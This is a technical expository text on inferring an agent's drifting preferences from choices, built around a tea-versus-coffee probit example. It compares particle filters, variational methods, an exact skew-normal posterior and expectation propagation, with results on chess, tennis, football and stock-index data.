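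Of the 450 possible results, 69 were missing. The sampler filled these in by data augmentation, drawing complete rankings that agreed with the observed order of the students present. An observer could treat a choice of tea over coffee the same way, as a ranking of all drinks in which only the order of those two is known.

After two weak students left the school early, their estimated ranks improved without any new results. As the old results lost influence, the belief about each student's rank spread over nearly all the ranks, which pulled its average toward the middle. By the year after one of them left, the belief about that student was almost uniform from 5th place to 18th. The same would happen to an unpopular drink that the shop stopped selling, and an observer who looked only at the best estimate would conclude that the agent had come to like it.

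### A new run for every choice

A chain of samples represents the observer's belief after one set of choices. The next choice changes the posterior for every week on record, so the observer has to run the sampler again. Starting from the last sample reduces the number of early samples to discard, but each run takes longer as the record grows, so the total work over T weeks still grows roughly as T².

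Rerunning the sampler after every answer is practical in some applications. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 drivers to each compare 100 pairs of simulated car trajectories. After every answer, they drew new samples of the driver's weights and used them to construct the next pair, for a total of 1,500 runs. They assumed that the weights were fixed.

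The amount of computation rises quickly if the observer also wants to plan ahead. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) use Pólya-Gamma sampling to rank items such as student essays from pairwise judgments. To find the most useful next comparison, they would have to run the sampler for both possible outcomes of every pair. Each choice of comparison would take 90 runs for 10 items and 380 for 20, so they use a Gaussian approximation for this step.

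### Move, weight, resample

A *particle filter* avoids the new run by keeping the samples and adjusting them as each choice arrives. Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith introduced the basic version, the *bootstrap filter*, in 1993 for tracking moving objects. The observer starts with N samples from the prior, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Move each particle at random according to the transition model.
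2. Weight each particle by the likelihood of the new choice, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Resample by drawing N particles with replacement, with probabilities equal to the weights. All the new particles have equal weight.

As a small example, suppose five particles start at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. No time has passed in week 1, so the particles do not move. The agent takes tea, and the likelihoods Phi(d) are 0.16, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.84. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.34. The weighted mean is 0.35, below the exact value of 0.564, mainly because the five particles are less spread out than the prior. The average likelihood is 0.5, which is the probability the observer gave to tea before the choice. Multiplying these averages over all weeks gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood.

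When the weights are uneven, the particles with low weights contribute little to the estimate. The *effective sample size*, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this loss. Here it is about 4, so the five weighted particles are worth about four equally weighted ones. Many observers resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as N/2.

Resampling might leave particles at −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. In week 2 each particle takes a random step with standard deviation 0.5, which separates the two copies at 1. Suppose they land on −0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.4. The agent takes coffee, and the weights become 0.43, 0.22, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.04.

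With 10,000 particles from the prior, the effective sample size after the first choice is about 7,500, and the standard error of the mean is about 0.01. The computation per choice stays constant, and the observer can discard each choice after using it. The observer can use any transition model they know how to simulate. If each week brought a 2 percent chance of a completely new taste for tea, the observer would redraw about 2 percent of the particles from the prior each week.

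### How particles run out

Without resampling, a few particles would soon hold nearly all the weight. Resampling prevents this for the present week but gradually destroys the record of the past. Each round copies some particles several times and drops others, so the survivors share more and more of their ancestors. Even with equal weights, all N particles typically descend from a single one after about 2N rounds, and uneven weights make this happen sooner. If the observer has 100 particles and resamples weekly, their histories will typically agree completely about the early weeks within four years. The particles can still represent the agent's present tastes well, but they are useless for smoothing. Windle and colleagues note that an additional backward pass can recover smoothed paths from particles, but it takes considerably more computation than filtering.

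Having many unknowns causes a more serious kind of *degeneracy*. One choice between tea and coffee leaves three quarters of the effective sample size. Suppose the agent makes twenty such choices on the first day, each in an unrelated category, and each particle holds all twenty utility differences. The effective sample size then falls to 0.75²⁰ of the original, or about 0.3 percent, which leaves 32 out of 10,000. With fifty categories, even a million particles would be far too few. The observer could run a separate filter for each category, but this fails when tastes are correlated across categories. Particle filters therefore suit utilities built from a handful of features better than long lists of separate options.

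If the observer takes the new choice into account when moving the particles, fewer of them land on values that don't fit that choice. For probit choices, the exact posterior that Fasano and colleagues found in 2019 gives the optimal way to move them.

The third problem arises when tastes do not change. The particles then never move, so resampling can only copy or delete existing values, and a deleted value never returns. In the five-particle example without drift, the value −1 would be lost permanently after week 1 if no copy of it survived. A common remedy is to run a short MCMC chain for each particle after resampling. This separates the copies without distorting the belief, but it requires using the whole record of choices again.

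Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, work in this fixed setting. They estimate the share θ_i of a population that would choose each product i, and they assume that these shares do not change. Each question offers some of the products, and the probability that a respondent picks product i is θ_i divided by the sum of the shares for the products offered. This is the Bradley-Terry rule extended to more than two options. After each answer, their algorithm weights and resamples the particles. It then chooses the next question based on the expected information from the answer, multiplied by the probability that the respondent answers at all.

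Fukuda and Inoue simulated 100 questions about 7 products, using 2,000 particles. Seven products allow 120 possible questions, and the program searched only some of them each time. Their method's final squared error was 0.0117, compared with 0.0130 for random questions. Choosing questions only by how informative the answer would be gave 0.0152, worse than random. Fukuda and Inoue had expected such a rule to favor questions that respondents tend to skip. The differences are small, and the paper does not report how much the errors vary between simulations.

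Their algorithm has no move step. If respondents answered all 100 questions, chance alone would leave only about 40 different values among the 2,000 particles, and informative answers would leave fewer. For a population whose tastes drift, the observer would add a random step to the logarithms of the shares and then rescale the shares to add up to one. The random step would also keep the particles distinct.

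## Variational inference

A sampler's estimate approaches the exact posterior if the sampler runs for long enough. *Variational inference* gives up this guarantee in return for speed. The observer picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, which replaces integration with optimization. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, call a 1987 procedure for a neural network arguably the first variational method. They recommend variational inference for large data sets and for trying out many models quickly, and MCMC for smaller data sets where the added precision justifies the longer computation.

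### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" usually refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the two densities swapped compared with moment matching. If q is the candidate distribution, the observer wants to minimize KL(q‖posterior), the average over q of log q minus the log posterior. The observer can't compute this directly, because the posterior contains the unknown denominator of Bayes' rule. Write y for the observed choices and u for the unknown utilities. The observer can compute

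ELBO(q) = average over q of [log p(y, u) − log q(u)],

where p(y, u) is the prior times the likelihood. This is the *evidence lower bound*, "evidence" being another name for the marginal likelihood p(y). Since p(y, u) is the posterior times p(y),

log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖posterior).

The left side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the bound never exceeds log p(y).

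In week 1 of the tea example, p(y) is one half and its logarithm is −0.693. If the observer ignores the choice and uses the prior as q, the bound is the average of log Phi(d) under the prior. Phi(d) is then uniform between 0 and 1, so the average is −1 and the divergence is 0.307. The best Gaussian has mean 0.564 and variance 0.676, close to the exact values of 0.564 and 0.682, and raises the bound to −0.695.

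### Why the variances come out small

This direction of the divergence penalizes q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and much less for missing part of the posterior. The best q therefore tends to be too narrow. The effect is slight for a single utility difference, but it can be large when the family leaves out correlations.

The *mean-field* family treats the unknowns as independent. If the posterior is a long, thin diagonal ellipse, a mean-field q cannot tilt to match it. A q as wide as the posterior in both directions would put probability in corners where the posterior has almost none, so the fitted q is narrower. For two jointly normal unknowns with correlation r, the variance of each under q is 1 − r² times its true value, which is the variance that unknown would have if the other were known. With a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of the variance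 is left.

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, show that when the unknowns are correlated, an independent approximation can match at most one of their variances, their precisions (the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix), or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall spread. This holds whichever divergence is used. For Gaussians, minimising KL(q‖posterior) matches the precisions, a result they credit to Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*. Minimising KL(posterior‖q), the direction expectation propagation uses, matches the variances.

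The factorial approximation can make the belief about each utility too narrow and the belief about their difference too wide. After the person chooses tea in week 1, the best independent Gaussians give each drink's utility a variance of 0.405 instead of 0.42, but they give the difference a variance of 0.81 instead of 0.68.

### Splitting the utility from the noise

The probit sampler alternated between drawing the noisy utility differences x and drawing the utilities. A mean-field method can replace these draws with averages, by treating d and x as independent. For tea in week 1, the observer repeats two steps:

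1. Given the average of x, written x̄, make the belief about d normal with mean x̄/2 and variance 1/2.
2. Given the mean m of d, make the belief about x normal with mean m and variance 1, cut off below zero. Its average is x̄ = m + phi(m)/Phi(m).

Starting from m = 0, the mean goes to 0.399, 0.481 and 0.500, and settles at 0.506, the peak of the exact density. The exact mean is 0.564. The variance stays at 0.5, while the exact variance is 0.682. If the observer knew x, the variance of d would be 0.5. Uncertainty about x adds another 0.182, which the split discards.

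The mean-field method understates uncertainty far more when the record is one-sided. After a hundred weeks of tea with a fixed d, the exact standard deviation of d is 0.43, but the method gives 0.1. It makes the observer overconfident because it ignores the strong dependence between d and the x's, which also slowed the sampler down.

### Carrying overconfidence forward

Suppose the observer starts week 2 from the mean-field belief. Drift raises its variance from 0.5 to 0.75, when it should be 0.932. The observer is too sure of the old estimate and so reacts too weakly to the choice of coffee. The mean moves to −0.063 instead of −0.147, and the predicted chance of tea in week 3 is 48 percent instead of 46.

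Drift keeps the error from growing without limit because old beliefs lose weight, but each new choice makes the observer overconfident again. The mean-field variance settles at 0.39, exactly what it would be if the agent reported x every week. With moment matching, the variance settles at about 0.60 for an agent who is nearly indifferent between the drinks. The mean-field variance also does not depend on what the agent chooses. The observer is therefore as confident after a long run of tea choices as after a mixed record, even though the run of tea gives little information about how strong the preference is.

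*Variational inference for the smoothing distribution in dynamic probit models* (Fasano and Rebaudo, 2021) fixes most of this with a *partly factorized* family. This family keeps the exact distribution of the utilities given the x's and assumes independence only between the x's of different weeks. With a single choice there is only one x, so the result is exact.

One test used 241 daily opening directions of the French CAC 40 stock index and a model with two drifting weights. Compared with exact sampling, the mean-field split made the standard deviations about 13 to 15 percent too small, and the partly factorized family made them about 4 to 5 percent too small. The partly factorized family took 1.1 seconds, compared with 115 seconds for exact sampling.

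### A Gaussian over the whole path

The observer can also drop the x's and fit one Gaussian to the whole path of utilities, d_1 to d_T. For a year of weekly choices, its covariance matrix has 1,378 distinct entries. The inverse of that matrix, called the precision matrix, has only 103 distinct entries that can be nonzero. A zero in the precision matrix means that two unknowns are independent once all the others are known. Since the transition model links only adjacent weeks, every entry more than one step from the diagonal is zero.

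In the tea example, the drift puts 8 on the diagonal of the precision matrix, except at the two ends, and −4 next to the diagonal. Each choice depends on a single week's utilities, so it adds to only one diagonal entry. The best Gaussian approximation therefore has this banded form, and the observer loses no accuracy by assuming it. *Gaussian variational approximation with sparse precision matrices* (2016) uses the same structure for a model of financial volatility. *Gaussian variational approximation for high-dimensional state space models* (2018) describes work by Archer and colleagues that uses neural networks to compute the band's entries from the data.

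Treating the weeks as independent, as a mean-field approximation across weeks does, would be a poor way to save more memory because it would understate the variance of d. In the middle of a long record in which the observer knew every x, the approximation would give a variance of 0.11, when the correct value is 0.24.

The table compares these families on the tea example. In every row except "carried forward", the observer refits both weeks after seeing the coffee.

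| Belief about d | Week 1 mean | Week 1 variance | Week 2 mean | Week 2 variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.564 | 0.682 | −0.147 | 0.582 |
| Gaussian over the path | 0.564 | 0.676 | −0.146 | 0.580 |
| Partly factorized | 0.564 | 0.682 | −0.145 | 0.562 |
| Mean-field split | 0.506 | 0.500 | −0.130 | 0.429 |
| Mean-field split, carried forward | 0.506 | 0.500 | −0.063 | 0.429 |

A single Gaussian has only one peak, which may be too few if the observer must also learn the drift variance. For such models, *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) builds a mixture of Gaussians, each with a banded precision matrix for the hidden states.

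### Jaakkola and Jordan's bound

For logistic choices, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan found a parabola that never rises above the log likelihood. With F for the logistic function, it is

log F(d) ≥ log F(ξ) + (d − ξ)/2 − ω·(d² − ξ²)/2, where ω = tanh(ξ/2)/(2ξ).

The two sides are equal at d = ξ and d = −ξ, and the observer can choose any ξ. Replacing the likelihood with this bound makes the posterior Gaussian. A choice of tea then acts as a report of 1/(2ω) with noise variance 1/ω, as in the Pólya-Gamma sampler, except that the observer computes ω from ξ instead of drawing it at random. The observer updates the belief with this report, sets ξ to the square root of the sum of the squared new mean and the new variance, and repeats until ξ stops changing. For tea in week 1, this gives a mean of 0.406 and a variance of 0.812, compared with exact values of 0.413 and 0.829 under the logistic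 likelihood.

*Conditionally conjugate mean-field variational Bayes for logistic models* (Durante and Rigon, 2017) proves that Jaakkola and Jordan's algorithm is exactly the mean-field method that treats the utilities and the Pólya-Gamma variables as independent, so it maximizes a proper evidence lower bound.

The bound works well in week 1 because ω varies little when d is small, but it can be poor for strong preferences. At ξ = 4 the parabola has almost seven times the curvature of the true log likelihood, which makes the belief too narrow. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) warns of this mismatch.

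### Seven million games of chess

In *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser (2019) apply variational inference to long records of comparisons among many options. They developed the method for sports but note that it also suits comparisons that reflect human preferences.

In their model, each feature has a score that changes over time as a Gaussian process, so its values at any set of dates are jointly normal. A random walk is one special case. An option's utility at a given time is a weighted sum of its features' scores, and the choice between two options depends on the difference between their utilities. If every option has a feature of its own, the model reduces to a separate utility for each option. The scores are independent in the prior, but the utilities of options that share a feature, such as caffeine, still move together.

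The algorithm treats different features as independent, but keeps a full Gaussian over each feature's path. Each choice gets a stand-in, which is an imaginary numerical report about every feature involved. The observer then repeats two steps:

1. For each choice, recompute the reports from the current belief.
2. For each feature, run a Kalman filter forward through its reports and a smoothing pass backward.

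The observer can minimize KL(q‖posterior) or use expectation propagation, and only step 1 differs. Minimizing KL(q‖posterior) uses the formulas of the extended Kalman filter, except that the observer averages the slope g and the curvature h over the current belief instead of evaluating them at its mean. For tea in week 1, with d as the only feature, this makes the choice equivalent to a report of 1.74 with noise variance 2.09, compared with 1.25 and 1.57 from the single parabola at the old mean. If the likelihood is log-concave, minimizing KL(q‖posterior) has a unique best solution and the algorithm is guaranteed to converge to it, a guarantee that expectation propagation lacks.

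Step 2 makes the method fast. Computing a feature's path directly from the covariance matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. Maystre and colleagues instead rewrite each Gaussian process as a state-space model with at most three hidden numbers per date. The filter and smoother then take time proportional to the number of observations, so an entire round of the algorithm does too. On a database of 7.2 million chess games from 1475 to 2017, a round took slightly over five seconds with 16 parallel threads. The algorithm typically needs fewer than a hundred rounds.

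To test predictions, they trained on the earliest 70 percent of each data set and predicted the rest, using all results up to the day before each match. The table gives the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a method assigned to the actual result, so lower is better.

| Data | Matches | Fixed skills | Elo | TrueSkill | Gaussian process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
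| Tennis, 1991–2017 | 618,934 | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.552 |
| Basketball, 1946–2018 | 67,642 | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.630 |
| Football, 1908–2018 | 19,158 | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.926 |
| Chess, 1950–1980 | 306,764 | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 | 1.026 |

The new model predicted results best on every dataset, by small margins. In tennis, it gave the actual result about 1 percent more probability than TrueSkill, which assumes a random walk and processes each match once. Allowing skills to change more flexibly cannot be the whole reason, because the best versions for tennis and chess also contained a random walk. Part of the gain may come from revisiting earlier matches. In football, even a version with fixed skills predicted results better than Elo and TrueSkill.

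Adding a feature for home advantage lowered the football loss from 0.926 to 0.900, far more than any model of change did. Similarly, when inferring someone's taste in drinks, accounting for the weather might help more than a better transition model. Maystre and colleagues also added a score for each pair of opponents, so that one player can have a special advantage over another. The model can then represent cycles such as rock-paper-scissors, and it predicted StarCraft games better than a model designed for such cycles.

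The mean-field assumption did not noticeably worsen predictions. On five years of basketball point differences, the approximate and exact posteriors had the same log loss to four decimals. The two versions of step 1 also predicted equally well, to three decimals, in all four sports. But predicting winners is a weak test of whether the variances are right, and ignoring correlations does less harm in sports than in a model of one person's tastes.

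### Learning the drift variance from the bound

Maystre and colleagues chose the parameters of each Gaussian process, including its drift variance, by maximizing an estimate of the marginal likelihood. Maximizing the evidence lower bound, which the observer has already computed, may not give the drift variance that best explains the choices, because the gap between the bound and the marginal likelihood can depend on the drift variance. Blei and colleagues say that selecting models by this bound sometimes works in practice but has no justification in theory.

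*Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) finds that, in a class of models with hidden variables, mean-field estimates of the fixed parameters become as accurate as maximum likelihood with enough data, although the method understates their uncertainty. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2021), in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, show that this can fail when the hidden quantity changes over time, because each new observation adds a hidden value to approximate. If the total error from these approximations grows as fast as the data, the parameter estimates can converge to the wrong values.

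Their proof uses a variational family that fixes the mean of every hidden value at zero, which is more restrictive than the families used by the methods above. In their simulations of commonly used methods, those that did not approximate the hidden values estimated the fixed parameters best. The methods often gave similar forecasts over short periods, but in some settings their forecasts diverged over longer ones. A few months of good predictions would therefore not show that an observer had found the right drift variance.

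### Choosing the next question

Speed matters most when the observer must consider many possible answers before asking a question. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses variational inference in this setting. The participant compares two alternatives at a time, each scored on several criteria. The utility is a weighted sum of features built from these scores, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The likelihood is Bradley-Terry, and the prior and the approximating family are both Dirichlet, a standard choice of distribution for such weights.

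The program maximizes the evidence lower bound using gradients estimated from random samples. The simplest estimate is very noisy, so Wang and colleagues use the *reparameterization trick*: they draw normal random numbers independently of the current q, then turn them into weights with a smooth formula that depends on q. The program can then differentiate through the formula. On one data set, this lowered the median variance of the estimated gradient from 7.35 to 0.02. An update takes less than a second, which makes it practical to search a tree of future questions and answers for the question expected to reduce the variance of the belief most over the whole session.

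They tested the inference on eight real data sets with simulated participants, who answered 20 to 80 questions. Their score measures how strongly the inferred belief supports the true order of each pair of alternatives. The average score ranged from 0.871 to 0.960 across the data sets, slightly better than without the trick (0.865 to 0.959). A rival method, which treats every answer as a strict constraint on the utility function, averaged 0.863 to 0.952. It did better on seven of the eight data sets when all answers were correct, but worse on all eight when 30 percent of the answers were biased, because a wrong answer can rule out the true utility function.

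In separate tests with up to ten alternatives and eight questions, the tree search left less uncertainty in the program's belief than six other ways of choosing questions did. Lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, especially with a method that tends to understate variance.

Wang and colleagues assume that the participant's preferences stay the same throughout a session, and leave changing preferences to future work. To follow a changing utility function, the program would need a predict step between answers. One simple option is to multiply all the Dirichlet parameters by a number between zero and one, which keeps the mean weights the same and increases their variances. For example, halving parameters of 12, 6 and 2 leaves the mean of the first weight at 0.6 and nearly doubles its variance, from 0.011 to 0.022. The wider distribution would then be the prior for the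 next answer.

The program currently refits its belief to all the answers after each question, so its approximation errors don't build up. But with the predict step, it would start each update from an approximate belief, and any overconfidence would carry over. The tree search would also have to allow for answers going out of date, which could make it worthwhile to ask the same question again.

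## 2019: an exact posterior for probit choices, and how the approximations compare

For decades, statisticians approximated the posterior in the dynamic probit model, partly because it seemed to have no exact formula. Fasano and colleagues found an exact formula in 2019. If utilities drift by Gaussian steps and choices follow the probit rule, the filtering, predictive and smoothing distributions all belong to the *unified skew-normal* family, and simple formulas update their parameters after each choice. Arellano-Valle and Azzalini had defined this family in 2006 to unify several kinds of skewed distribution. *Scalable expectation propagation for generalized linear models* (2024) credits Durante with first showing that the family contains the posterior when the unknowns don't change over time.

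The formula is hard to use for long records, but it gives statisticians an exact answer against which they can measure the approximations.

### What the signs reveal

As before, let x_t be d_t plus a standard normal error, so that the agent takes tea when x_t is positive. The first utility difference, the weekly steps and the errors are independent normal variables, and every d and every x is a sum of some of them. All the d's and x's are therefore jointly normal. The choices reveal only the signs of the x's, so the belief about d_t is the distribution of one normal variable given the signs of t others. By Bayes' rule, its density is

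p(d_t | choices) = n(d_t) · P(observed signs | d_t) / P(observed signs),

where n is the normal density that d_t would have if the observer had seen no choices. Both probabilities on the right are t-dimensional normal probabilities, and this is the unified skew-normal density. In week 2 of the tea example, n has variance 1.25, the denominator is 0.172, and the probability of the two signs given d is Phi(0.73·d)·(1 − Phi(d)).

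The observer stores the variance of n, the correlation of d_t with each x, and the correlations among the x's. If the prior mean were not zero, it would also store some means. A week of drift raises the variance of n and weakens the correlations between d_t and the old x's. A new choice adds one x to the list and changes nothing else, whereas in the Kalman filter a new report changes both the mean and the variance.

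For tea and coffee, d_1 has a variance of 1 in week 1 and a correlation of 0.707 with x_1. In week 2, d_2 has a higher variance, 1.25, and a lower correlation with x_1, 0.632. The correlation of x_2 is 0.745 with d_2 and 0.471 with x_1.

The probability of the next choice is a ratio of two normal probabilities. The chance of a second tea after tea in week 1 is

P(x_1 > 0 and x_2 > 0) / P(x_1 > 0) = 0.328/0.5 = 0.656,

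as in the earlier calculation. After tea and then coffee, the chance of tea in week 3 is a three-dimensional probability divided by a two-dimensional one, 0.0787/0.1719 = 0.458. The denominator is also the marginal likelihood of the record so far, so the observer can use the same formula to compare drift variances.

The result extends beyond the two-drink example to agents who compare a different pair of options every week, and to utilities that are weighted sums of features. The agent can also make several choices at once with correlated noise, which could arise if a passing mood affected all of them. The theorem doesn't cover logistic choices, and Fasano and colleagues leave choices among three or more options to future work. They also assume that the observer knows the drift variance.

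### Exact samples for a few hundred choices

After a hundred choices, the ratio involves a hundred-dimensional normal probability. The observer can avoid computing it by sampling. Given the x's, d_t is simply normal, with the mean and variance from the Kalman filter. To draw one exact sample of d_2 after tea and coffee, the observer:

1. draws x_1 and x_2 from their joint normal distribution, given that x_1 is positive and x_2 negative;
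2. computes the weighted average (2·x_1 + 3·x_2)/7;
3. adds a normal error with variance 3/7.

Each sample is independent of the last, so there is no chain that could mix slowly. The first step is the hard part. The simplest method is to draw the x's without restriction and keep only the draws with the right signs. For tea and coffee, it keeps 17 percent. But if the observer typically gave each of the agent's choices a 70 percent probability beforehand, it would keep about one draw in 110 million after a year. Fasano and colleagues instead use Botev's 2017 algorithm, which proposes x's from a distribution that favors the right signs, then accepts or rejects them in a way that keeps the samples exact.

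This works for up to a few hundred choices. Fasano and colleagues report that about 300 observations take a couple of minutes. One programmer who used the same approach in a ranking tool with fixed preferences measured a few milliseconds per sample for up to about 100 comparisons and 50 milliseconds for up to about 200. Computing the entropy of the belief, a measure of its overall uncertainty, was too slow because it requires many evaluations of the high-dimensional normal probability.

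A few hundred choices may be enough when tastes drift, because older choices are less informative about current tastes. Even with a drift variance of 0.01, evidence from a hundred steps ago has about 1/20,000 of the weight of the latest evidence. An observer could therefore run the exact sampler on a moving window of recent choices, although the window should be longer if nearly all the choices go the same way. The limit on the number of choices is more serious for an observer who wants to smooth a long history or whose agent's tastes hardly change.

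### Moving particles with the choice in view

For longer records, Fasano and colleagues used their result to improve the particle filter. The bootstrap filter moves each particle at random and only then checks whether its new position fits the choice. In the dynamic probit model, the observer can take the choice into account first. From a particle at d_1, the chance that the agent takes coffee in week 2 is

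Phi(−d_1/√1.25),

because the drift and the noise together have variance 1.25. The observer weights the particles by this probability, resamples them, and then moves each one by drawing from the exact distribution of d_2 given d_1 and the choice of coffee. Among methods that sample utilities this way, it makes the weights as even as possible given the previous particles, which is why statisticians call it "optimal".

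In the earlier example, the five particles were at −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 before week 2. Their effective sample size was 3.5 with the bootstrap filter's weights and is 4.0 with the new weights. The observer also resamples before moving the particles, so two copies of the same particle end up in different places.

A filter that Andrieu and Doucet published in 2002 does better still. Its particles are histories of x's instead of utilities. Each particle represents the exact normal distribution of d given its history, which the Kalman filter computes. This technique is called *Rao-Blackwellization*. Fasano and colleagues use their formula to explain the advantage. Once the x's are fixed, the rest of the belief is Gaussian, so sampling it step by step only adds error. They improved this filter slightly with a *lookahead* version, which settles each x only after the next choice is observed.

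### Ninety-seven days of a stock index

Their test used the CAC 40 data, in which each day's "choice" is whether the French index opened above its previous close. One drifting coefficient sets the probability of a rise on days when Japan's Nikkei index opened down, and a second is added when the Nikkei opened up. Each coefficient has a prior variance of 3 and a drift variance of 0.01 per day, which the researchers chose by comparing marginal likelihoods.

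The 2019 version of the paper compared the methods on the belief for day 97, using 100 runs of 100,000 samples for each method. It measured error by the Wasserstein distance from the exact answer, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the first coefficient, the average error was 0.0017 with exact sampling, 0.0033 with the Rao-Blackwellized filter, 0.0067 with the bootstrap filter and 0.0185 with the extended Kalman filter. For the second, it was 0.0625 with the extended Kalman filter and 0.0022 with exact sampling.

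The version published in 2021 averaged the errors over all 97 days and added the two new filters. These are its results for the first coefficient:

| Method | Error with 1,000 samples | Error with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 0.0192 | 0.0020 |
| Lookahead particle filter | 0.0256 | 0.0027 |
| Rao-Blackwellized particle filter | 0.0270 | 0.0028 |
| "Optimal" particle filter | 0.0664 | 0.0069 |
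| Bootstrap particle filter | 0.0724 | 0.0073 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.0611 | 0.0583 |

Exact sampling also has some error, because any finite sample differs from the distribution it came from. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bootstrap filter would need about 13 times as many samples as exact sampling to be equally accurate, and the Rao-Blackwellized filter about twice as many. The "optimal" filter barely improves on the bootstrap filter, so the choice of what to sample mattered much more here than how the particles were moved.

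More samples hardly help the extended Kalman filter, since its error comes from the Gaussian approximation. With only 1,000 samples, it was still more accurate than two of the particle filters on this coefficient. Its average error over the 97 days is about three times its error on day 97, so it must have done worse on some other days, probably the first ones, because a parabola fits poorly when the prior is wide. If the tea drinker's prior variance were 3 instead of 1, one choice of tea would move the extended Kalman mean to 0.82 and the exact mean to 1.20.

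An error of 0.058 is still modest, because even an observer who could see every x would be left with a standard deviation of at least 0.3 for this coefficient.

### Expectation propagation for the whole path

The 2019 and 2021 comparisons left out expectation propagation, whose means were within a thousandth of the exact means in the tea example. Anceschi, Fasano and Rebaudo (2023) applied it to 241 days of the same index in *Expectation propagation for the smoothing distribution in dynamic probit*. They treat the coefficients on all the days as one list of fixed unknowns with a correlated Gaussian prior, which lets them use the moment matching formulas each time the algorithm revisits a day.

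Its smoothing estimates were slightly closer to the exact ones than those of the partly factorized variational method. Both methods were clearly more accurate than the mean-field split, which pulled the coefficients toward zero. Fasano and Rebaudo had compared the two variational methods in 2021 and found that, for the second coefficient, the average error in the mean was 0.008 with the partly factorized method and 0.031 with the mean-field split.

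Expectation propagation took 0.43 seconds, the partly factorized method took 0.27 seconds, and the mean-field split took 0.20 seconds. Drawing 10,000 exact samples took 36 seconds. For a record of this length, an observer who needs the answer only once might as well wait for the exact samples.

In this form, the work in each pass of the approximation grows with the cube of the number of days, so a record twice as long takes about eight times as much work. The algorithm of Maystre and colleagues avoids this cubic growth. Anceschi and colleagues point out that expectation propagation has fewer theoretical guarantees than the alternatives, so the case for it depends mainly on tests like this one.

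### Tennis, football and chess

These tests measure how close a belief is to the exact one. Most users of rating systems care more about predictions, which Duffield and colleagues compared in 2023. They fitted each method to three years of results from women's tennis, English Premier League football and professional chess, then predicted the following year. The table gives the average log loss for that year (lower is better).

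| Method | Tennis | Football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, adapted for draws | 0.636 | 0.973 | 1.001 |
| Glicko | 0.636 | – | – |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| TrueSkill2 | 0.668 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Particle filter | 0.639 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Discrete skill levels | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.976 |

Glicko has no score for football and chess because it gives no separate probability for a draw. TrueSkill2 is a later version of TrueSkill that uses moment matching and lets skills drift. The last method restricts each player's skill to a finite list of levels and applies the forward algorithm to one player's list at a time.

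Duffield and colleagues conclude that methods based on an explicit model significantly outperform Elo and Glicko. The football and chess scores support this, but in tennis Elo did as well as the discrete method and better than the particle filter. Guessing 50 percent for every tennis match would score 0.693, so even the best method gave the actual results only slightly more probability than that guess would.

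Using more of the data helped more than using a better approximation. Modeling the number of goals in football, instead of just the result, lowered the loss to between 0.950 and 0.954. In chess, every method had a loss of about 0.80 on the training years and at least 0.97 on the test year, a far larger gap than any between the methods.

TrueSkill2 did unexpectedly worse than the other methods in tennis. It also did worse on the training years (0.650, against about 0.640), so overfitting can't be the cause. Duffield and colleagues attribute this to *expectation-maximization*, the algorithm they used to estimate the initial variance and the drift variance. It computes the smoothing distributions with the current drift variance, sets the drift variance to the average squared change under those distributions, and repeats. In the tea example, one exact round after a choice of tea and then one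 of coffee would raise the drift variance from 0.25 to 0.264, because a reversal is slight evidence of faster change.

If the smoothing distributions are only approximate, the algorithm can settle on the wrong values. The researchers ran it for 1,000 rounds from three starting points. With the particle filter and the discrete method, it found the values that made the results most probable. TrueSkill2's Gaussian approximation distorted the likelihood, so the algorithm missed those values.

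This can't be the full explanation, because the extended Kalman filter also uses Gaussians and had the best tennis score. Duffield and colleagues left it out of this part of the analysis because they expected it to resemble TrueSkill2. The safer conclusion is that an observer who learns the drift variance this way should check the result against a few other values, and a simple grid search is enough for this because only two parameters are unknown.

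All the methods in the table also keep a separate belief for each player, so the comparison can't show how much an observer of one person's tastes would lose by ignoring correlations.

### Why a poorer belief can predict almost as well

The forecast of the next choice depends only on the average of Phi(d) under the belief. The slope of Phi never exceeds 0.4, so a Wasserstein error of w can change the forecast by at most 0.4·w. On days when the Nikkei opened down, the extended Kalman filter's average error of 0.058 could shift the forecast by at most 2.3 percentage points on average.

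Small errors matter even less under log loss, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the error. Near even odds, a forecast that is off by 2.3 points adds only about 0.001 to the expected loss. After choices of tea and then coffee, the extended Kalman filter gives tea a 46.7 percent chance in week 3, when the correct figure is 45.8. This error adds less than 0.0002. If the observer made the same error every week, it would take about 48,000 weeks of choices for the difference in scores to reach two standard errors.

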